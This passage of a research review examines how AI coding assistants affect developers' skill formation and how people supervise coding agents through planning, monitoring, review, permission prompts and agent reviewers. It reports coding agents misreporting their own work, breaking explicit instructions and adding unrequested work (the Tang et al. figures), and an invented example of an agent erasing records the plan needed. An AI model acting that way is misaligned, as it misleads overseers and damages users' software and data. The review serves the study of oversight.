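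The 12 people in the first three rows scored an average of about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. Frequent exchanges with the assistant were not enough to protect learning. The people who repeatedly asked it to debug their code asked more questions than the other low scorers, but they scored lowest and took the longest. Those who asked only about concepts worked much like centaurs and were faster than everyone except those who delegated everything.

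Participants chose their own style, so differences in ability could explain the scores, as with the centaurs and cyborgs. The groups were also tiny, and the 86% score came from two people. The experiment's evidence that access to AI reduced learning on average is much stronger than its evidence for any particular way of avoiding the loss.

The study also tested learning within minutes of the task, so it can't show whether the gap would close after a month of using Trio. The assistant was a chatbot, and an agent that writes, runs and corrects the code by itself makes it even easier to delegate everything, which a hurried beginner may then be more likely to do.

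### Evidence from puzzles, courses and contests

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar experiment with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles first without AI, then with AI help that might be available on request, and finally without it again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. The first phase measured participants' prior ability, which Shen and Tamkin's quiz could not do because nobody knew the library beforehand. But participants chose whether to ask for help, and people who are struggling are more likely to ask. The experiment extends the concern about learning beyond software, although a session of puzzles is very different from professional work.

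Other studies of learning have found similar results, with exceptions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, AI repeatedly improves immediate performance while later unaided performance stays flat or falls, but that the results vary considerably with the design of the assistance. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two-thirds of which reported superficial learning from over-reliance. It also cites research in which beginners with code generators finished faster and did not uniformly learn less, and some used the generated code to understand the subject better.

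The evidence over longer periods is observational. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to the entrants of two international competitions. Codeforces does not enforce any restriction on AI, while the competitions ban it and supervise contestants in person. The results are consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to supplement their practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice. Two programmers could therefore submit equally good work online but differ greatly in what they can do without AI. The study also bears on the failure to form a skill, but Yao could not randomly assign people to ways of practising, and ambitious programmers may both practise more and use AI more carefully.

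### Endoscopists who lost the AI's help

None of these studies shows that experts lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence of such loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The study measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

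Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Because these were experienced doctors doing their normal work, the result is more relevant to the loss of an old skill than a half-hour experiment with beginners is.

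But its design is weaker than Shen and Tamkin's, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI. The study compares two periods, and anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed, although the drop remained after the researchers allowed for age and sex. In the later period, the centres used the date to randomly decide which examinations would have AI. That allows a fair comparison of examinations with and without AI in those months, but not of the two periods.

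Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They could have grown used to waiting for the highlight and searched less carefully when it was missing, a habit that a warning might correct. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen hospitals first, as the electronics manufacturer did with its teams, and periodically test all the doctors without it.

The same approach could test whether regular practice without AI preserves a skill, as Bainbridge proposed. Researchers could randomly assign experienced developers to code by hand for, say, one day a week, and compare them after six months with colleagues who used agents every day. None of the experiments here did this, and a convincing one would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the expected difference between the groups in standard deviations.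 Shen and Tamkin found a *d* of 0.74, which requires about 29 people per group, close to the 26 they had. Skills that people have used for years probably fade slowly, so the effect could be smaller. To detect one half as large, a trial would need about 117 people per group, and everyone in one of the groups would have to give up their agents for one day every week.

### Skills people may no longer need

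The people who learned less may not have needed to learn more. The four developers who had AI write all their code finished first and ran into few or no errors. A quiz score of 39% may not matter for someone who will always have the assistant when using Trio. Anthropic expects remembering the details of code to become less important than being able to design systems. Usage records can show how far people already work beyond what they have learned. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) tracks, over 28 months, the programming languages in which developers produce code with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But a developer who publishes code in an unfamiliar language may still be unable to fix it.

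In the Polish study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had without AI before its introduction. The comparison between periods is unreliable for the reasons already given, but it provides no evidence that AI had made the doctors' own skill unnecessary.

Whether someone needs a skill depends on how often the AI fails and how hard it is to manage without the skill when it does. The developers who delegated everything finished about 5.5 minutes sooner than the average developer without AI. Suppose one such task in 50 later breaks in a way the AI cannot fix, and someone who never learned the library needs four extra hours to repair it. That averages 4.8 extra minutes per task, slightly less than the time saved. If one task in 20 breaks, the average is 12 minutes, and learning the library would have been worthwhile. Better agents weaken the case for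 learning, but they also leave people with less practice, so each remaining failure may take longer to repair.

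## Observing developers as they supervise coding agents

Experiments that measure how much faster people finish a task with AI seldom show how they divide their attention while an agent works. To study this, Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers and used their observations to revise Sheridan's account of supervisory control. They then looked for the same activities in developers' discussions on Reddit.

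### Nineteen developers and 102 discussions

Each developer brought a task of about 40 minutes from a real project, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system or adding tests to a web service. They worked with their usual agents, shared their screens and thought aloud. Afterwards, the researchers showed them Sheridan's five stages and asked them to draw a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers built a framework from the first eight sessions and checked it against each of the other 11, which led them to remove one stage and add one loop.

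People probably behave more naturally on their own code than on a set exercise, but some may watch an agent more closely when a researcher is watching them. Seeing Sheridan's stages first may also have led them to divide their work in a similar way. Park and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that 40 minutes is too short to show how supervision changes over a long project.

The second part of the study used 102 Reddit threads with 12,912 comments from May to August 2026. Nearly all came from forums for users of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. A language model tagged passages about supervision in thousands of threads, and the researchers kept the threads with the most tags. In a random sample of 30 of these threads, they marked 366 passages about reviewing an agent's work, 73 about monitoring it and 40 about fixing code by hand. These figures count what enthusiasts write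 about, so they can't show how common a practice is in ordinary companies. A developer who corrects a typo by hand, for example, is unlikely to post about it. Neither part of the study measured whether any way of supervising leads to better software.

### Seven stages instead of five

| Stage | What the developer does | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and criteria for success, often over several drafts | Monitor or Wait |
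| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes, sometimes adding a prompt | Wait, Review, or Plan if the approach is wrong |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Monitor or Review |
| Review | Reads the code, runs tests and tries the feature | Teach, Manual Fix, Update Assets or the next Plan |
| Teach | Prompts the agent again with a correction | Monitor or Wait |
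| Manual Fix | Corrects the code by hand | Review |
| Update Assets (optional) | Writes lessons into files that guide later agent work | The next Plan |

The supervisors Sheridan described made a plan and then translated it into commands the machine could carry out. A coding agent can act on a plan in ordinary language, so the plan is also the first instruction, and the Teach stage now covers only corrections. Review became a separate stage because participants saw judging finished work as a different activity from watching it happen. They also distinguished waiting from monitoring. While waiting, one participant planned the next task and another watched YouTube.

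The change from Learn to Update Assets matters for skills. In Sheridan's scheme, supervisors improve their own understanding of the system. Writing a rule into an instruction file can support that learning or replace it. The rule improves the agent's next attempt, but the developer may later forget the reason for it, and a new colleague who inherits the file may never learn the reason.

### One task from plan to release

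One participant's task was to add a dashboard and deletion features to an app. In an invented version of the deletion work, a developer at the company with the invoice service wants to let staff delete a customer.

The developer writes a short plan and asks the agent to question it before it starts. The agent asks what should happen to the customer's old invoices. The company needs them for its accounts, so the developer adds that the agent must keep them and must not change the code that creates invoices.

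For the first few minutes, the developer reads the agent's log. When the agent starts to add an unnecessary second confirmation box, the developer corrects it with a brief message, and it carries on. Then it begins to erase database records that the invoices depend on. Because the whole approach is wrong, the developer stops the agent and changes the plan so that deleted customers are hidden, not erased. The second attempt begins well, so the developer leaves the agent running and plans another task.

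The agent later reports that every test passes. The developer tries the button and finds two problems. The deleted customer still appears in search results, and the button says "Remove" where the rest of the app says "Delete". The search problem affects several files, so the developer describes it to the agent and lets the agent fix it. The developer changes the button's label by hand because that is quicker.

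Park and colleagues' participants gave similar reasons for their choices. They often prompted again because they had left something out of the first instruction. They fixed code themselves when the change was simple or when they expected more prompting to waste time.

Prompting again can also take more time than it seems. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Some felt they had to review all the code again after each new prompt, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. If a prompt takes one minute and a full review takes 15, a correction through the agent takes the developer 16 minutes. Making the correction by hand in ten minutes and checking it for two would be faster.

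Before moving on, the developer adds a line to the project's instruction file telling agents to hide customer records instead of erasing them. The feature goes live, but nobody has thought of the program that emails payment reminders overnight, so it keeps emailing customers whose records have been hidden.

### What developers have to keep checking

The Reddit discussions revealed three demands that come up at several stages: keeping the agent's work in line with the developer's intent, making sure the code is good as well as functional, and understanding what the agent has built.

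Agents can depart from what the developer intended by changing the criteria, making assumptions or adding work that nobody asked for. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for cases where a developer objected to what an agent had done. Among the 16,118 cases they found, agents had broken an explicit instruction in 38%, misread the developer's intent in 27% and misreported their own work in 23%. Some cases involved more than one. Many misreadings began with a vague request. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got a page that scrolls forever.

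Only 9% of the cases reached a visible resolution in the logs, and 91% of those needed the developer to correct the agent. The 91% figure partly reflects the method, because a mistake that an agent fixed before anyone objected would not count as a case. The cases also exclude mistakes that nobody noticed.

Code can do what the developer wanted and still be hard to maintain. Reddit users complained of repetitive and overly defensive code, and some checked for duplicated or unused parts. In the delete feature, the agent might copy the rule for hiding customers into six files. Every test would pass, but a developer who later changed the rule would have to update all six.

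Developers also need to understand code they did not write. One person Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent a long time working out where to make a very small change, such as to a font size. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, describe the result of accepting such code as "comprehension debt". Teams put off understanding code that works, which makes it harder to change or repair later. One of their 20 interviewees said that a week's changes used to amount to a few hundred lines and could now reach 10,000 or 20,000, so people had begun to give up reading them. The interviewees all build coding agents for a living, and developers elsewhere may adopt agents more slowly.

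### More planning and lasting instructions

Many developers on Reddit put more effort into the plan so that they have less to correct later. Some have the agent interview them until it has no more questions, or ask two models for rival plans and have each criticise the other's. Their plans state what the agent must leave alone as well as what it should build, and some list the files it may change. One user recommends defining in one line when the work is done, so that anything beyond it is clearly extra.

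Part of the time saved on coding moves to planning. Stolze and Strässle interviewed five practitioners for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026). One of them, a software architect, estimated that two-thirds of the time now goes into refining the specification. Some Reddit users said that good plans let agents run for days or finish in a single pass, but neither study compared the total time with and without the extra planning.

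A detailed plan can also give false reassurance. Several of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees judged an agent's work largely by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. That assumption is risky, given Tang and colleagues' figures on broken instructions. The interviewees also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed summaries for signs of trouble, and trusted agents more in areas they did not know themselves. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Others were stricter, and one insisted on understanding every line that would join a larger system.

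Reusable instructions save developers from repeating corrections. One Reddit user keeps a file of the agent's past mistakes. Another got tired of writing the same review comments and built a linter, a program that checks code against fixed rules, to catch those problems automatically. An agent may overlook a written rule, especially in a long session, but a linter applies its rule every time. In the delete example, a check that blocks any command to erase customer records would be safer than a written instruction not to use one.

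Instructions also need maintenance. Lyu and colleagues found that a new version of the underlying model can make old rules unnecessary, or even harmful if they hold back a more capable model. A team that keeps adding rules may eventually supervise its current agent with rules written for an earlier one's weaknesses.

### Agents that check other agents

Developers also delegate some of the supervision to software. Reddit users described practices that could be combined as follows. One agent writes the code. After each edit, a hook (a small program triggered automatically at a set point) runs the most relevant test and reports any failure before the agent builds on the mistake. A reviewing agent then compares the finished change with the plan and sends it back until it finds nothing wrong. Some developers use a reviewing agent from a different company, or run separate reviews for security,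 missing tests and needless complexity.

One agent can watch for others that have become stuck. In one user's set-up, a program passes messages between two agents, but pauses the exchange and alerts the user if anything strange happens. The user deals with the problem and otherwise sees the work only after the agents have checked it. Someone still has to decide beforehand what the agents should check, how they should respond to problems and when they should stop.

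Checks that replace manual review could let a developer supervise many more agents. The architect in Stolze and Strässle's study estimated that reviewing an agent's work by hand takes three to four times as long as the agent takes to produce it. At that rate, the earlier fan-out calculation would limit a developer who reviews everything by hand to about 1.3 agents. To reach the six agents of the earlier example, other checks would have to do most of the reviewing, and the developer would have to be able to safely skip whatever those checks cover.

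Records from GitHub, a website where developers share code, show more clearly how common the practice is. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They found an AI review on 8.8% of them, and a review by a different AI product on only 1.6%. The practice grew quickly in 2025, from about 100 reviewed pull requests in the first quarter to more than 80,000 in the third. The true share may be higher, because these records miss reviews that agents do on a developer's computer before the code reaches GitHub.

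### How well agents review code

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should let other agents review agents' code, and step in only when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. The paper is right that people are poor at finding subtle errors in large changes, as the sabotage study mentioned earlier also suggests. But recent tests show that agents often miss them too.

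Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to judge correct and incorrect versions of the same pieces of code. The models were right 53% of the time, little better than chance. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect versions, while the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Using them as reviewers would therefore let errors through or send correct code back for unnecessary repair.

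Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, obtained somewhat better results with three Claude models that could run the code and write their own tests. The models reviewed 90 bug fixes, 55 of which were wrong despite passing a standard set of tests. They accepted 65% to 78% of the wrong fixes at low effort and 45% to 51% at high effort, and rarely rejected a correct one. For 32 of the wrong fixes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked, so some of the acceptances may have been reasonable. Agents like these could be useful for catching some errors cheaply, but they are not reliable enough to make the final decision.

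A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors will together miss only 9% if they miss errors independently, but still 30% if they always miss the same ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are likely to share blind spots, especially when they have no specification to check the code against.

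A model from another company may still have difficulty with the same things. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents 280 series of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the last. All ten agents failed on their first attempt at 16% of the series. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of series that all ten failed would have been less than one. The result concerns writing code, but it suggests that a model from another company may not provide an independent view.

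A poor reviewer can also damage good work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 72% of programming problems without review and 90% after Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its work. When Codex reviewed Claude's work instead, Claude's success rate fell from 91% to 83%. The reviewers could not run the code, and both models are now outdated, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents. A team would still need to test a pairing before assuming that it helps.

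These results weaken the case for waiting to review an agent's work until it reports uncertainty. Requiring review above a certain level of risk is more promising. For example, a company could require a person to check every change that deletes data or affects who can see it, however confident the agents are.

### Errors that pass every layer

Stolze and Strässle describe supervision as a set of layers. Preventive measures, such as specifications and instruction files, guide the agent before it writes anything. Automatic checks, such as tests and linters, examine what it has written. People handle the questions that nobody can turn into a rule. Here is how these layers would work for the delete feature, with agent reviewers added:

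| Layer | What it could catch | Why it misses the reminder emails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and instruction file | Erased invoices | The plan does not mention reminders |
| Tests and linters | A deleted customer who still appears in search, if a test covers it | Nobody wrote a test for reminders |
| Reviewing agent | Extra work or a departure from the plan | The code matches the plan |
| Developer | A confusing button | The developer forgot that the reminder program exists |

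The tests and the reviewing agent both rely on the plan, so an omission in the plan can pass through every layer, even though the layers look independent. More reviewers with the same instructions would probably not help. A reviewer that searched for every program using customer records might find the problem, and so might a colleague who once worked on the reminders.

Existing tests can mislead every layer in another way. According to Lyu and colleagues, teams sometimes judge an agent by whatever tests are available, even if they are incomplete or out of date. An agent can then satisfy a requirement that the company no longer wants, and its reviewers will accept the result because the tests pass.

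Missed errors are especially harmful when later work depends on them. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents completed about 95% of requests when they started from correct code. They got through a whole series without a mistake 39% of the time, close to the 36% in Alenezi's 20-step example. Later repairs raised the share of series that ended correctly to 51%. But a request was about twice as likely to fail when the code it built on contained a mistake, and agents seldom found old mistakes on their own.

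Telling the agent only that its work had failed, and giving it one chance to fix it, raised the share to 59%. In an experiment with two of the models, naming the failed test once helped about as much as rejecting the work three times without explanation. A developer who tries each feature before requesting the next, and describes what went wrong, can therefore prevent some of this build-up without reading all the code.

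### Expertise when people stop reading every line

Some errors appear only over time. Stolze and Strässle use "false correctness" to describe code that looks right and works but does not fit the rest of the system or is hard to explain. A manager at an energy company told them about a project in which AI-generated changes had accumulated for months faster than people could review them. When the design problems became visible, developers had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature. The manager thought the developers might have noticed the problems sooner without AI, because they would have produced less code.

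The practitioners still wanted people to supervise, but not necessarily to read every line. One proposed a standard that Stolze and Strässle call operational explainability, which requires that people be able to find out how the system works and diagnose a fault when they need to. Diagrams, activity logs and design summaries make this possible. How much people should understand in advance depends on what could go wrong. Nobody may need to read the code of a prototype that the team will soon throw away, but the architect wanted developers to understand every statement in a change to a live database.

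Human expertise then consists largely of judging whether a design suits the system, knowing the history and constraints that nobody wrote down, and deciding when to look more closely or stop an agent. The practitioners thought that people who could do this demanding work were already scarce. The evidence comes from five interviews that one researcher analysed, and one interviewee later became a co-author. It shows what experienced people think the job now requires, but not whether someone with this expertise catches more errors than a careful reader of code.

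It is also unclear how people can keep this judgement if they seldom work on the code. Some developers in Lyu and colleagues' study hand faulty code that they don't understand back to an agent, then test the repair. That keeps the software working but leaves the developers no better able to explain it. Among those surveyed, 54% rated this approach effective, the lowest figure of any practice in the study. One Reddit user instead occasionally rewrites a risky function without an agent, "just to keep the map in my head". This resembles the regular hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, but it takes time the developer could spend supervising more agents.

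## What usage records show about who decides and who succeeds

The studies in the previous section followed a few dozen developers closely. Companies that sell coding agents have records of hundreds of thousands of people at work, which contain less detail about each person but show how common a way of working is. Anthropic, OpenAI and the maker of the code editor Cursor have published findings from such records, and all three have a commercial interest in the results.

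### Planning and execution in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the transcripts. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning and execution, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. This gives each session two scores, the user's share of planning decisions and the user's share of execution decisions.

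Applied to the delete feature from the previous section, the method might produce this list:

| Decision | Type | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Old invoices must stay | Planning | User |
| Hide customers instead of erasing them | Planning | User |
| Ask staff to confirm only once | Planning | User |
| Staff cannot undo a deletion | Planning | Claude |
| Which files to change | Execution | Claude |
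| How the database marks a hidden customer | Execution | Claude |
| How to remove hidden customers from search | Execution | Claude |
| Which tests to run | Execution | Claude |
| Change the button's label by hand | Execution | User |

This user made 75% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The real averages were about 70% and 20%. Anthropic's summary is that people decide what to build and the agent decides how.

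The example also shows what the shares leave out. The user gets credit for keeping the old invoices, although the agent raised the question. The payment reminders that kept going to hidden customers are not on the list, because nobody thought of them. The shares also count trivial and crucial choices equally. Anthropic counts the choice of approach as planning, although it falls somewhere between deciding what to do and deciding how to do it.

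The figures describe only sessions in which a person and Claude take turns. Anthropic excluded runs started by programs and use through other companies' editors or its own software development kits. A developer who writes a script to launch agents every night makes the planning decisions once, outside these sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, so the 70% probably overstates how much people decide across all the agents' work.

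### How close typical use comes to a hierarchy

A typical session in the study had about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions in response to each prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. It took about eight actions per turn in sessions where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Those actions are often quick. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study of the same product, found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns resemble the case of the developer who comes back an hour later. The top 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and at least 45 minutes in early January 2026. So in a typical session, Claude decides how to carry out the work, as an agent in a hierarchy does, but the person hears from it about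 as often as a cyborg would.

Running several agents at once is also less common than practitioners' accounts suggest. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed records of Codex, OpenAI's agent, for the week before June 11, 2026. About 67% of users on business plans and 64% of those on personal plans never had two agents working at the same time. Among OpenAI's staff the figure was 11%, and 29% ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week. OpenAI's employees have no usage limits and know the tool unusually well, though, as Johnston and colleagues suggest, they may show where other companies are heading.

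Codex users have been handing over larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of personal users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated these durations, and the sample was small and limited to users who let OpenAI train on their data. The first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour, so people seem to hand over most of a job at the start and then send smaller corrections.

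### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve its actions automatically. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Their greater use of automatic approval may therefore not mean that they supervised Claude less.

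The two trends are consistent because a user can stop an agent either by refusing it permission or by interrupting it. Suppose the agent in the delete example is about to erase customer records. A new user sees a request for permission and refuses it, which does not count as an interruption. An experienced user who has turned off those requests has to notice the problem in the log and stop the agent, which counts as an interruption.

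A change of settings could therefore produce the whole increase. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and these rates stay fixed. If sessions are equally long, a rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% of sessions lifts the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, since someone who had stopped watching would rarely interrupt. But the increase doesn't show that experienced users catch more of the errors that matter. To compare how new and experienced users supervise, one would also need to know how often new users refuse an action. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from those who gave up early even when they started.

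Approving every action is not necessarily stricter oversight. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* notes that people sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission, a form of complacency that automation researchers would expect. Claude Code now has a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent starts, which shifts their attention from single steps to planning decisions.

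The autonomy study also classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops) and sometimes to request a password or other access (12%). These access requests are exceptions in the sense used for hierarchies. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

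These habits may not spread easily beyond software. Anthropic notes that people can test, compare and review code before releasing it. Where checking a result takes the same expertise as producing it, as it may in law or medicine, users may be slower to turn off approvals or may supervise differently.

### What expertise adds

In the June study, the model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based this rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. The rating has little to do with job titles. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they specify exactly which rules a script must apply to the accounts and spot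 the case it gets wrong.

The model then classified each session by whether it had achieved what the user wanted. "Verified success" also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on type of work, subject, month and estimated value, and separated software workers from everyone else.

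| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Many successful sessions leave no hard evidence, so the low rates of verified success do not mean that most sessions failed. Experts gained little more than intermediate users, and a working knowledge of the subject brought most of the benefit. This is only partly consistent with economic models in which the most knowledgeable people gain most from autonomous AI.

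Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. But much of that gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After controlling for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up the expertise scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41%, which would raise a novice's five actions to about seven instead of 12.

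### One model rates both the user and the result

The study's weakest point is that the same model measured both expertise and verified success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise is what the user asks Claude to verify, and one sign of verified success is a passing test. A user who asks for tests is therefore likely to score higher on both, even if the code is no better.

Suppose novices and experts both succeed in 60% of their sessions, but novices leave hard evidence in a quarter of those successes and experts in half. Verified success is then 15% for novices and 30% for experts, which is about the published gap even though both groups succeed equally often.

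This problem affects the broader measure less, because that measure requires no hard evidence. By that measure, 23% of novice sessions failed outright, compared with 8% or 9% at intermediate level and above. But the model's rating of a user's competence may still be lower when the session ends badly, because the rating takes in the whole session. The most likely explanation is still that people who know their subject have some real advantage, but its size is uncertain.

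Anthropic checked its classifications in two ways. Automatic records showed changes to code in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as writing or changing code, which supports the labels for the type of work but not those for expertise. The classifications also agreed with those of a stronger model in most sessions, though the two models could both be wrong about a person's expertise.

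A better test would measure expertise before the session and success some time after it, for example by checking whether the code was still in use a month later. Anthropic cannot see what happens to the code after a session, but outside researchers could run a similar test with *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of real agent sessions that grew from 205 software projects in April to 707 in September. They could apply the instructions Anthropic gave its model, which are published, to these sessions, have people rate the same users, and follow the code afterwards. According to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the developers all chose to share their sessions, so they are unlikely to be typical. An independent check would still be worthwhile, since Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits from the message that it rewards expertise and works for almost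 anyone.

### Whether coding is still a protected skill

Anthropic's model could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions. It was instructed not to assume that someone who codes is a programmer, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts should count as a lawyer. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. On the broader measure, the rates were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven points of the software group on verified success, and managers were slightly ahead of it. Managers may be good at directing an agent, or they may just be more likely to tell it when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

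If these figures are roughly right, not knowing how to code no longer does much to stop people from producing working programs. That threatens the status of programmers whose main advantage was that others could not write programs at all. Both groups improved over the seven months and the gap between them stayed about the same, so there is no sign that outsiders are about to overtake programmers.

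The comparison is less informative about who should be responsible for software that other people depend on. Lawyers who use a coding agent are probably more interested in technology than most lawyers, and may choose tasks they can manage. They can also read a few contracts to check a script that finds missing clauses. A bookkeeper working on the invoice button would know what belongs in the file, but might not think to check whether one customer could download another's. The relevant domain expertise there is knowledge of how software fails. The session could still end with passing tests and a thank-you from the bookkeeper, which Anthropic's method would record as a verified success.

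The records also cannot show how people learned enough to direct an agent. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October and April. That is good for productivity, but it may also mean people get less practice at debugging, if Shen and Tamkin are right that they learn it by resolving errors themselves.

### Experience measured outside the transcript

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago avoided part of this problem by using years of work experience, which do not depend on how a session went. His paper, *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work*, draws on records from 1,000 organisations that use Cursor. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises the results for 86,665 developers. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate. If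 the average developer accepts 50% of its changes, someone with 6.6 more years would accept about 53%. The relationship held after allowing for role, seniority and sector.

With autocomplete, by contrast, less experienced developers accepted more suggestions, so the larger gains for juniors in the Copilot trials may not carry over to agents. Experienced developers were also more likely to have the agent plan before it wrote code, by 1.6 percentage points for the same 6.6-year difference in experience, and people who planned first accepted more of the results. Sarkar, quoted by LeadDev, suggests that agents may move developers from typing code towards "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents".

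However, acceptance is an ambiguous measure of skill. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Cursor's own account of the study, Schulz offers three possible explanations for experienced developers' higher acceptance rates. They may be better at using agents, more confident in judging code (though not necessarily more accurate), or working on better-defined tasks. A high acceptance rate can also come from knowing too little to object, since designers, who usually know less about code, accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did.

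The study also has some evidence on output. After Cursor made its agent the default, 24 organisations that already used the editor merged 39% more code changes, relative to the trend in eight organisations that did not yet have it. They did not reverse a noticeably larger share of changes in the following six months. The comparison group is small, and six months may be too short for design problems to surface.

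In the Codex records, workers early in their careers used the agent more for writing code, and executives and managers used it more for documents. But engineering operations, the work of running and maintaining software systems, was the largest category at most levels of seniority, and Johnston and colleagues warn against concluding that juniors code while seniors manage.

### Who reviews the extra code

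When more people can produce code, someone has to decide whether to accept it. In open-source projects, anyone may propose a change, and a small group of core developers decides whether to accept it. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied projects owned by Microsoft in the year before and the year after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. The preview supported five programming languages, so the researchers compared developers who used those languages with those who used others. They defined core developers as the quarter of developers who had contributed the most commits (saved sets of changes) before the preview.

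| Change relative to unsupported languages | Least active quarter | Core developers |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +43.5% | −19% |
| Pull requests submitted | +17.7% | +7% (could be chance) |
| Pull requests reviewed | +1% (could be chance) | +6.5% (could be chance) |

The 19% fall in core developers' commits is clear, but the 6.5% rise in the code they reviewed is only weakly significant, with a confidence interval from about −1% to 14%. The fall in commits is usually summarized as a fall in output, but core developers submitted no fewer pull requests, so they may partly have bundled the same work into fewer commits.

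Extra reviewing probably doesn't explain the whole drop in commits. By the paper's estimate, each core Microsoft developer reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits, or about 16 fewer commits for each extra review. These developers averaged about six commits per pull request, so one review would have to take as long as writing two or three pull requests for reviewing to account for all of it.

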